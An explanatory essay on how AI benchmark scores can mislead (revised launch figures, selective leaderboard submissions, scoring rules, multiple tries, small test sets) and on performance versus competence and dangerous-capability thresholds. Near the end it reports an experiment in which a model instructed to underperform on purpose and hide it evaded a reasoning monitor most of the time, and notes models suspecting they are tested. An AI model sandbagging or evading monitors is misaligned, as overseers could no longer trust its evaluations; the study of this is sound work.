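OpenAI published its announcement of Astra shortly after 2 p.m. in New York on 3 September, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different numbers. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. The table shows the main changes, and its last column shows the values from a later copy of OpenAI's page.

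| Result | First version | Revised version | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, rate of invented answers | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, rate of invented answers | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Sol, ExploitBench (June–August) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
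| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most results vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, harness and run, and that the company had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious, saying that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for marketing, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". They also complained that the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, gives almost no details of the test for invented answers, not even the number of questions.

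Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the changes, because the model version, harness and grading usually keep changing in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to state what changed whenever they revise a score.

The revisions in the table went in both directions, and OpenAI later undid most of them. That fits a rushed launch at least as well as a search for flattering numbers. The complaint about missing details holds either way. Without the number of questions, a reader can't tell whether the difference between 4.2 and 2 percent is larger than chance would produce.

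Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 also changed, from 98.6 percent in the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists to 99.9 percent in the published version. Both are ARC Prize's results with the Provider Adapter, the first at maximum effort and the second at high effort. OpenAI notes at the bottom of its page that it reports the highest score at any effort, which explains the change. Choosing the highest score adds little here, since the six adapter runs average 98.3 percent, but in general the highest score from several runs is partly due to luck.

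The change to ExploitBench concerned how much work a model could do. In OpenAI's version of the test, a model has to exploit 20 recent flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. Sol scored 5.5 percent, which OpenAI attributes in a footnote to the benchmark's limit of 300 turns. OpenAI says that customers would not face that limit and that Sol scored 11.5 percent at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. The company told Forlini that the higher score reflected a level of reasoning it doesn't sell. Astra scored 39 percent, about seven times Sol's lower score and a little over three times its higher one. On a related test, ExploitGym, OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for both models to see their full abilities.

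### Publishing only the best version

Companies can also choose which version of a model is scored. In April 2025 Meta advertised its new Llama 4 Maverick with a second-place rating of 1,417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. But that rating was for an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. Meta denied that it had artificially boosted its results, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later conceded that the company had "fudged" them, as Forlini recounts.

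*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the ones they liked. It also found that Meta tested 27 versions before launching Llama 4. To see how much chance affects ratings, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings 17 points apart.

If Meta's 27 versions had all been equally good, and chance had shifted each rating by a typical 10 points up or down, Meta could have expected its top version to be rated about 20 points too high. This is because the best of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. The versions surely differed in quality too, and choosing the best is a normal part of developing a product. LMArena replied that it tried to honour every developer's requests for tests,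 and that a company isn't being treated better than others if it submits more versions.

Collecting new votes after the choice would remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck. It wouldn't fix the larger problem in the Llama 4 case, where people voted on a different model from the one they could download. The results in Forlini's table may have a milder form of the same problem, because OpenAI ran its tests in a research environment or through its programming interface, and it warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different answers.

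### Steady progress that looks sudden

The rule for scoring a model's run can make the same progress look gradual or abrupt. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and the model has probability $p$ of getting each one right. If a mistake in any step ruins the result, the model completes the task with probability $p^{10}$.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
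| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a developer releases a series of models that get 50, 70, 80, 90 and 99 percent of steps right, a benchmark that counts only finished tasks will show almost no success for the first two and then a sharp rise. Scoring the individual steps would show steady improvement. Real models can sometimes notice and fix a mistake, so they would finish more tasks than the formula predicts.

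This arithmetic was central to a dispute about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. If abilities appear without warning as models grow, developers can't predict which dangerous abilities the next model will have.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring caused much of the suddenness. They gave arithmetic problems to models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Scores jumped as the models got larger when an answer counted only if every digit was right, but the same outputs improved smoothly when they measured how many changes each answer needed to be correct. They also asked more questions and found that small models that had seemed to score zero were slightly better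 than chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One required the answer to match the key exactly, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the correct option highest. Its experiments also made sudden "abilities" appear in image-processing models by using a harsh enough rule.

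Jason Wei, who led the 2022 study, answered that an exact match is often what people care about. A calculator, for example, needs to get every digit right. Du and colleagues (2024) found that jumps remained on some tests even with a score that varies smoothly. Their paper, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predicted text in general. On those tests, models stayed at chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level and then began to improve.

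In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and other colleagues (2024) later showed that success on a multiple-choice question depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one. The probabilities on the wrong options are hard to predict from the model's size, so a smooth measure of the right answer doesn't always reliably forecast the score.

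The 2023 study is therefore a good reason to doubt that a jump in a score reflects a jump in ability, but it doesn't rule out a jump in ability. If the concern is whether a model can complete a ten-step cyberattack, the relevant number is the success rate for the whole attack. Evaluators can also measure the success rate for each step, which may give some warning before the whole-attack rate rises.

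The best score on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness rose from 0.5 percent in March 2026 to 62.7 percent in September. The benchmark squares each model's efficiency relative to people, which could exaggerate the rise. But ARC Prize observed that once a leading model figures out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Most of the increase must then have come from levels that earlier models never finished, and it would remain without the squaring.

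### Credit for unfinished work

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer. OpenAI reports scores of 72.6 percent for Astra, 70.2 for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are "partial scores", which give credit for parts of a task. A binary score would count only completed tasks.

A reader can't work out the binary score from the partial one. If there were 100 tasks, Astra might complete 60 and average 31.5 percent credit on the other 40, or complete 20 and average about 66 percent on the other 80. Both results give a partial score of 72.6 percent, but a company that wants to let the model handle its customer records unsupervised would find the first far more useful.

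The two rules can rank models in opposite orders. A model that completes half the tasks perfectly and makes no progress on the rest scores 50 percent under both rules. A model that gets nine tenths of the way through every task scores 90 percent with partial credit and zero without it. The second model might be better for someone who can finish the last step themselves, and the first for someone who can't check the work.

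OpenAI also reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. The published scores are not adjusted for this difference. A 40-minute limit per task would probably have widened Astra's lead, because Sol would have had to stop before finishing many of its tasks.

### More than one try

If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem and gets $k$ independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is

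$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 30 percent chance of solving a task on each independent try, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is $1-0.7^{10}$, or about 97 percent. A developer could therefore report 30 or 97 percent for the same model, depending on whether it allows one try or ten. The chance that all ten tries succeed is $0.3^{10}$, less than one in 100,000.

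The formula assumes that every problem is equally hard for the model, which is rarely true. OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, where a model must work out what a program does without seeing its source code, show how misleading this assumption can be.

| Model | One try | Within four tries | Formula's prediction for four tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 99.98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 96.2% |

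Sol gained only 13 points from three extra tries, while the formula predicts a gain of 40. It evidently solves some programs almost every time and others almost never. With extra tries, Astra solved more than nine tenths of the tasks it had missed on a single try, so its failures were much less consistent. A second or third try would therefore help someone using Astra more than someone using Sol.

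Repeated tries are useful only to someone who can recognise a success. An attacker can tell whether a break-in worked and can run the model until it does, so that risk is best judged by the model's success rate within four tries, or forty. But a patient who gets four different diagnoses can't tell which is right. For work that must succeed every time, it is better to count a task as solved only if every try succeeds. A model that is right 90 percent of the time has only a 35 percent chance of getting ten cases in a row right.

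Counting the problems solved across separate runs can also give a higher total than any single run achieved. AI models have collectively solved every problem in FrontierMath Tier 4, but no model in OpenAI's table solved them all in its scored run.

### How much 43 questions can show

FrontierMath Tier 4 has 43 problems. Suppose a model solves 21 of them, or 48.8 percent. As with the 100 contract questions, treating the problems as a random sample gives a standard error of

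$$\sqrt{\frac{0.488\times 0.512}{43}}\approx 0.076$$

and the 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 34 to 64 percent. The result is consistent with a model that would solve a third of such problems and with one that would solve almost two thirds. To narrow the range to three points either way, the benchmark would need more than a thousand problems. Running the model again on the same 43 would reduce the effect of luck in each run, but not the uncertainty about whether these problems are typical.

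Comparing two models on the same problems removes some of this uncertainty, but often not enough. Suppose a rival solves 25 of the 43 problems, including seven that the first model missed, and misses three that the first model solved. Two equally good models that differed on ten problems would split them at least this unevenly about a third of the time.

All the FrontierMath scores in OpenAI's announcement and its revisions correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 41, which suggests that OpenAI left out two of the problems. Claude Fable 5.1's drop from 87.8 to 78 percent was then a drop from 36 correct answers to 32. Astra's 97.6 percent is 40 out of 41. This close to the maximum, the simple formula gives an upper limit above 100 percent. The Wilson interval, which works better here, gives a range from about 87 to nearly 100 percent, so Astra is clearly very strong on such problems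 but might still fail one in ten.

ARC-AGI-3 has a similar limitation. Its semi-private set contains 55 environments, each scored from 0 to 100 percent, so an average of 62.7 percent has a margin of at most about 13 points either way, whatever the individual scores were. Astra's scores of 62.7 percent at maximum effort and 59.3 percent at the next level down are too close to show that the extra effort helped. TNW noticed that Chollet gave the Standard score as 66 percent in a post, and that difference is also small compared with the margin. The 37-point gap between the two harnesses is far too large to be explained by the choice of environments.

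## Testing how the system gets its answers

Even a carefully run test with a fair scoring rule doesn't show how the system got its answers. Psychologists distinguish *performance*, how someone does on a test, from *competence*, the ability the test is meant to reveal. A pupil may score above their competence by copying from a neighbour, or below it because they have lost their glasses. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons of people with machines should make the same distinction. A machine may get a right answer through a shortcut that would fail on slightly different questions, or a wrong one because of an obstacle unrelated to the ability, such as an image it can't read.

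Researchers try to tell these cases apart by asking systems to state the rule they used and by altering the test items. They also compare how systems and people organise concepts, and look inside a model for a record of the situation it is dealing with.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

ConceptARC is a set of grid puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1, but simpler. Each puzzle tests one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which introduced the set, suggested that the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles might be too hard to be useful for research.

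In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave 480 of these tasks to three models and asked for both the finished grid and the rule in words. They then sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and those that didn't fit the examples at all. For comparison, they also sorted rules that people had written in an earlier study.

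One puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects, and one person gave that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size, then by the number representing their colour, and removed the first two. Its rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the numbers that appeared least often, took the second smallest, and happened to get the right answer.

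| | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, puzzles as text | 75.6% | About 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, puzzles as text | 60.4% | About 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, puzzles as text | 55.0% | About 19% |
| People, puzzles as images | 73.0% | About 7% |

o3 beats people by 2.6 points when only the grids are scored. If a correct grid counts only when the rule given with it is the intended one, o3 scores about 55 percent. The human score is less certain, because for about 19 percent of people's correct grids, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. People score 54 percent if none of those rules were the intended one and 68 percent if all of them were, so o3 is somewhere between level with people and 13 points behind.

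When they received the puzzles as images, as people had, grid accuracy instead understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 got 29.2 percent of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40 percent of the tasks. Gemini got 5.8 percent of the grids right and 23.5 percent of the rules. The models often misread the size of the grid, which has little to do with abstract reasoning.

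The rule a model states may not be the one it used to solve the puzzle. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the grid in more than 90 percent of the cases they checked, but the two could also match because the model chose an answer first and then described it. We also don't know how people would have done with rows of digits instead of pictures, and they might have used numerical tricks too.

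Researchers can alter the test items to study how a model gets its answers without relying on its own explanation. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "@". The puzzles were logically unchanged, yet GPT-5.2's accuracy fell substantially on both sets. The researchers think that training on ARC tasks had fitted the model to the usual digits, a mild form of contamination. Unfamiliar symbols may also be harder for a language model to read, in which case the drop is weaker evidence about how it reasons.

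### Defining a concept and using it

A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly will usually assume that the pupil can recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask when the same assumption is safe for a model. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels every possible example valid or invalid, and call the correct one $f^*$. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, which form the set $F_h$. A set of questions $S$ is a *keystone* if no human misunderstanding survives it:

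$$\text{if } f\in F_h \text{ and } f(x)=f^*(x)\text{ for every }x\in S,\text{ then } f=f^*$$

Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will define the form wrongly and repeat the mistake in every haiku they write, so one question is enough to expose it. For models, a correct answer shows understanding only if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. A model that answers such questions correctly but still misunderstands the concept has what Mancoridis and colleagues call "potemkin understanding", after the villages that were only facades.

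Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The researchers then asked each model to classify, produce and edit examples of the concepts it had defined correctly.

| Task after a correct definition | Published "potemkin rate" | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify examples | 0.55 | About 28% |
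| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate in the first row so that 1 would mean guessing, because a model that guesses will classify half the examples correctly. A critical forum post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, suggests that the doubling was meant to make the numbers look bigger, and halves the rates for all three tasks to undo it. But the paper's caption describes this scaling only for classification, so the 40 percent error rates for producing and editing examples should not be halved.

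The post's better objection is that nobody measured how often people make the same mistakes. Students memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition may be a poor keystone even for humans. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answered this by also requiring several correct classifications before crediting a model with passing. The models then did only modestly better on further examples. This makes it less likely that the definition was simply too easy a test, but there is still no human baseline. The post's author guesses that the human error rate is probably below 20 to 30 percent, which is plausible but untested.

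Another of their experiments doesn't depend on a comparison with people. The researchers asked each model for an example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether that example fit the concept. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted in about 32 percent of cases, and those of the reasoning model o3-mini in fewer than 2 percent.

These models are old, and some current ones are much better at applying a definition they are given. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) gave models questions whose prompts redefined a term. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8 percent of 1,244 items, GPT-5.6-terra on 95 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63 percent. This test is easier in one respect because the prompt supplies the definition, so Astra's score doesn't show that it would pass every test in the Potemkin study.

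### Five uses of the same rule

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the idea to newer models and to ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Five tests required a model to write a program that carried out the puzzle's rule, judge whether five pairs of grids followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 88 percent of the puzzles in the usual way but passed all five tests on only 38 percent. Kimi K2.5 solved 63 percent in the usual way and passed all five tests on 39 percent. A buyer who wanted a model that could reuse a rule would have little reason to prefer Claude, despite its higher score on the standard test.

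Much of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test. A model with an 85 percent chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 44 percent of the time. All five models in the study did better than such a calculation predicts, because a puzzle that is easy in one test tends to be easy in the others. To find out whether variety itself mattered, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. Variety made a small difference. Five different tests exposed at least one new failure in 25.5 percent of trials, compared with 20.2 percent for five repetitions of one test.

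*PotARCin* also reports that when a model's program was correct and its answer to another test was wrong, the two agreed 21 percent of the time on ARC-AGI-1. Low agreement is expected here, since a correct program and a wrong answer will usually disagree. Each test also took place in a new conversation, so a model may have found the right rule in one and a different rule in another. People may do the same when a puzzle allows more than one reading, but no group of people has taken all five tests.

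In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used a simpler check. They generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three worked examples and ten test grids that follow the same rule. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model they tested, got 63.5 percent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 percent.

If Qwen had either mastered each rule or missed it completely, it would have solved all ten grids for about 63 percent of the puzzles. Careless slips alone don't explain why it did so for far fewer. A model that knew the rule for 70 percent of the puzzles and got one grid in ten wrong on those would average 63 percent and solve all ten grids for 24 percent, almost exactly as Qwen did. But it would solve at least one grid for only 70 percent of the puzzles, while Qwen did so for 93 percent. On many puzzles, Qwen must therefore have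 used a rule that worked for only some grids, or applied a correct rule very unreliably. A benchmark with one test grid per puzzle would count many of these partial successes as full ones.

### Comparing which objects seem alike

*Representational tests* compare how a system and people organise the same concepts. In representational similarity analysis, a researcher asks people how different each pair of objects seems and calculates the distance between the model's internal representations of the same pairs. The researcher then checks whether the pairs that people rate as more different also tend to be further apart in the model. This example uses four objects, which make six pairs. The distances are invented, and a larger number means that the objects seem less alike.

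| Pair | Distance, people | Distance, model | Rank, people | Rank, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry and lemon | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fire engine and yellow taxi | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cherry and fire engine | 6 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Lemon and yellow taxi | 7 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Cherry and yellow taxi | 9 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Lemon and fire engine | 10 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

If $d$ is the difference between the two ranks of a pair and $n$ is the number of pairs, the Spearman correlation is

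$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 14}{6\times 35}=0.6$$

People and the model both separate fruit from vehicles, and that alone produces the overall correlation of 0.6, which looks like fair agreement. Among the four pairs that mix a fruit with a vehicle, people put objects of the same colour closer together and the model doesn't. The correlation for those four pairs is −0.4.

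Changde Du and colleagues (2025) used a related method on a much larger scale in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They gave models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out, collecting 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects. From these they calculated a position for each object on 66 dimensions, many of which matched recognisable properties, such as being an animal or a food. The positions were similar, but not identical, to those calculated from human judgements. Because they are based only on the models' answers, they describe a pattern of judgements but don't show what produces it.

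Models and people can arrange concepts in similar ways for very different reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which text-only models arranged colour words in a way that resembled human colour perception. Those models had never seen a colour, so they must have picked up the pattern from the way people write. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) found that models also differ from people when generalising a new grammatical pattern, because they depend more on meaning.

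A different arrangement doesn't show that an ability is missing, either. The model in the invented example ignores colour when it compares objects, but it might still name all four colours correctly. Mondorf and colleagues compared internal organisation with ability in real models. They measured how often a model's internal representation of a puzzle was closer to that of another puzzle with the same operation (such as recolouring or moving objects) than to that of a puzzle with a different operation. Chance would give 50 percent. Qwen3.5-27B reached 73.4 percent at its peak, while VARC, a tiny model trained only on these puzzles, reached 86.2 percent. Yet VARC got 17.6 percent of the test grids right, against Qwen's 63.5 percent. The two measurements aren't strictly comparable, because VARC learns a separate code for each puzzle, but its tidy internal arrangement clearly didn't make it good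 at the task.

The same study found that Qwen grouped puzzles more by operation than by the concepts they were designed to test (64.5 percent). A solver can use the concept of "inside and outside" to pick out the right objects without classifying the whole puzzle by it, so this result does not show that Qwen lacks the concept.

### Centaur and its critics

Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) compared a model's choices directly with people's in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained a language model on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than established psychological models did. It also predicted choices well in some altered versions of the experiments, and the further training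 made its internal activity match human brain activity more closely.

Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but dispute that it captures human cognition. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues pointed out that the model could recall strings of digits far longer than any person can hold in mind. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some experiments with an order to always give a particular answer. Centaur's choices still resembled those of people who had read the original instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in the sequence of choices, which let it predict people's behaviour without following the task.

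Centaur's results with the altered instructions are strong evidence against the claim that it reasons through an experiment as a participant does. They matter less to a psychologist who only wants to predict how people will behave in an ordinary version of the experiment. Centaur's success also has little to do with whether it has reached a high capability level, because predicting people well requires reproducing their mistakes, which a system that always made the best choice would not do.

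### Looking for a board inside the model

A model that predicts moves in a board game might keep track of the board, or it might only have learned which moves tend to follow which. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Emergent World Representations* with Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board and flip their opponent's. They trained a small language model on lists of legal moves without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Then they trained a *probe*, a separate program that predicts what is in each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong for fewer than 2 percent of squares. With an untrained version of the model, it was wrong for about a quarter, so training must have put information about the board into the model's internal activity.

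A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the model's internal activity to represent a disc of the opposite colour. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when that board could never arise in a real game. This kind of intervention is much better evidence than a correlation. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge they haven't yet tried intervening on the groupings they found in Qwen.

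A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the information may be present in a form the researchers didn't test for. Simple probes did poorly on Othello until Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained them to detect "my discs" and "my opponent's discs" instead of black and white discs.

Other models predict well without a coherent picture of their subject. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi journeys in New York. The models almost always gave legal turns, but when the researchers reconstructed a street map from their directions, it contained roads that couldn't exist. The models also became much less reliable when they had to take detours. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a model that accurately predicted the paths of planets. When they adapted it to predict the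 forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity.

The Othello and taxi results don't conflict, because one model can track its situation even if another doesn't. All of these models were small and trained for a single purpose, so the results can't establish what a system like GPT-6 Astra does.

### Astra's notes and people's spoken thoughts

Nobody outside OpenAI can probe Astra in this way, but in ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness it writes notes for its next move. ARC Prize examined them and found a shorthand that Astra had made up during the games. One note records the turn, the player's coordinates, whether the player is carrying anything and which way it faces. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", lists planned changes to two coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize describes the notes as symbolic world models and concludes that Astra can work out how an unfamiliar environment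 behaves and use this to reach a goal.

When Astra could also run code, it wrote a program for finding its way through a maze-like game, then added programs for combat and for moving patrols. Another program compared Astra's predictions with what happened in the game. Predictions that Astra checks and corrects are better evidence of a working model of the game than a fluent description. The notes are easier to interpret than internal activity because anyone can compare them with the game. But ARC Prize shows only a few examples, and it doesn't report the obvious test of changing a note to see whether Astra's next moves change.

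*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) reports comparable evidence from people. The researchers paid participants to play the 25 public games while thinking aloud, and kept 144 successful games from 64 people. They also gathered 250 published runs by AI systems. For each game they listed the mechanisms, such as "clicking a green support removes it", and looked for the first sign that the player had recognised each one. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this labelling, and 97 of the 100 recognition labels the researchers checked were correct.

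| | Games finished | Mechanisms with evidence of recognition | Recognised mechanisms later lost or misremembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, Standard harness | 12 of 25 | 77.5% | 55 of 221 |
| Astra, Provider Adapter | 25 of 25 | 41.2% | 4 of 132 |
| People | All (selected for finishing) | 78.1% | No figure |

Astra finished more than twice as many games with the Provider Adapter, which preserves its private reasoning, but left much less evidence that it had recognised how they worked, probably because it had less need to write things down. An evaluator who insisted on visible evidence of understanding would therefore have marked Astra lower in the harness where it played better. In the Standard harness, Astra lost track of a quarter of the mechanisms it had recognised (last column), which fits the idea that forgetting held it back there. Some losses with the adapter may have been hidden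 along with the reasoning.

People and AI systems differed in how they learned. Half of the human games included a description that left out details, such as saying that an enemy "follows" the player, compared with 14.3 percent of successful runs by other models in three specially built harnesses. People tried something just to see what happened in 40.6 percent of their information-gathering actions, compared with 10.7 percent for the AI systems. Both corrected about three quarters of the wrong conclusions they had accepted (11 of 15 for people and 451 of 593 for the AI systems). The AI systems' much larger number of errors may partly reflect how much more they wrote down.

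The data can't show whether people or models understood the games better, because Liu and colleagues kept only people who finished, the AI systems had different budgets, and some systems revealed more of their reasoning than others. Even the successful people gave no sign of recognising about a fifth of the mechanisms, so the lack of such a sign is weak evidence that a person or model didn't understand a mechanism.

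### When reliable performance is enough

Chen and colleagues base their case that AGI has arrived on how machines behave, which is also how people judge one another. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model which correctly answers 95 percent of a random sample of exam questions should get about 95 percent of similar questions right, however it reaches its answers. But they object to assuming that the model also has the other abilities of a person with the same mark.

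That assumption doesn't matter if a company claims only that its model can review standard leases. A large test on leases like those its customers use is enough, even if the model relies on patterns no lawyer would recognise. Beger and colleagues don't call the models' unintended rules incorrect, and note that unfamiliar strategies can be useful in science. But if the company says its model reasons about contracts as a lawyer does, correct answers alone can't prove it. The ConceptARC results show how often a correct answer can come from a different idea.

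Most claims fall between these two, because users want a system to cope with cases that nobody tested. Altered test items are usually the best evidence for such claims. An evaluator could give a contract term an unusual definition, as some real contracts do, and see whether the model's answer changes. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* found contract questions that GPT-5.6-terra answered correctly with the definition but incorrectly without it, because it then assumed the word's usual meaning. Forced detours exposed the taxi models' weakness in the same way, and an evaluator could have tried them without looking inside the models.

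Evidence from inside the model is more useful for deciding what to test next than as a requirement for accepting a verdict. If a probe suggested that the contract model tracks the names of the parties but not their obligations, an evaluator could write contracts in which the parties swap obligations halfway through, and check whether the model's answers reflect the swap. Requiring internal evidence for every verdict would go too far, because outsiders can't get it for most leading systems and researchers still disagree about what it shows. It would also let a critic reject any amount of reliable performance, much as the critics of chess computers could.

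## Deciding whether a dangerous capability has been reached

A company can test a lease-reviewing model on thousands of leases, but it can't let anyone try to make a biological weapon to find out whether a model would help, so it has to judge from safer tasks that resemble parts of the work. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out how each company makes such judgments. Anthropic describes the principle behind its policy as "if-then" commitments, under which the company has to have certain protections in place if a model exceeds a certain level of ability.

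The company that wants to release a model also decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

### When tests can't rule a capability out

A developer can rule a capability out, show that the model has it, or treat the model as having it because the tests couldn't rule it out. Failing a fairly easy test is enough to rule a capability out. If a model can't find the mistake in a routine laboratory procedure, it probably can't coach a beginner through a dangerous one. Passing that test doesn't show that the model can coach the beginner, because making a weapon takes many other skills. To show that a model has the capability, the developer needs a demonstration close to the actual task. The developer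 can arrange such a demonstration for a cyberattack in a closed laboratory, but not for a biological weapon.

Ruling out dangerous capabilities was easier when models were weak. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model with its ordinary protections if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Today's models pass the easy tests, so a developer without a harder test can neither rule out a dangerous capability nor show that the model has it.

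OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that Astra has reached the Critical level in cybersecurity but is below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution.

A low score is weaker evidence than it used to be that a model lacks a dangerous capability. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, since better prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more ability. A model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy also fell when it was told to do badly. OpenAI then told both models to hide what they were doing. A monitor that read their reasoning still caught Sol nearly every time, but it caught Astra less than 11 percent of the time. OpenAI concludes that it probably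 couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to hide deliberate underperformance.

Astra held back only when instructed to, and OpenAI doesn't report that it did so in the real tests. But models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. A model can get a low score by hiding an ability, but a model that lacks the ability can get a high score only by cheating or remembering the answers.

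### What the thresholds require

The table paraphrases the main thresholds. The Anthropic entries follow version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Threshold | What the model would have to be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (biology and chemistry) | Give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats |
| OpenAI, Critical (biology and chemistry) | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without a person |
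| OpenAI, Critical (cybersecurity) | Find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems without a person, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (known weapons) | Significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
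| Anthropic, CB-2 (new weapons) | Replace the scarce experts that a well-funded team would need to develop and use a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19 |
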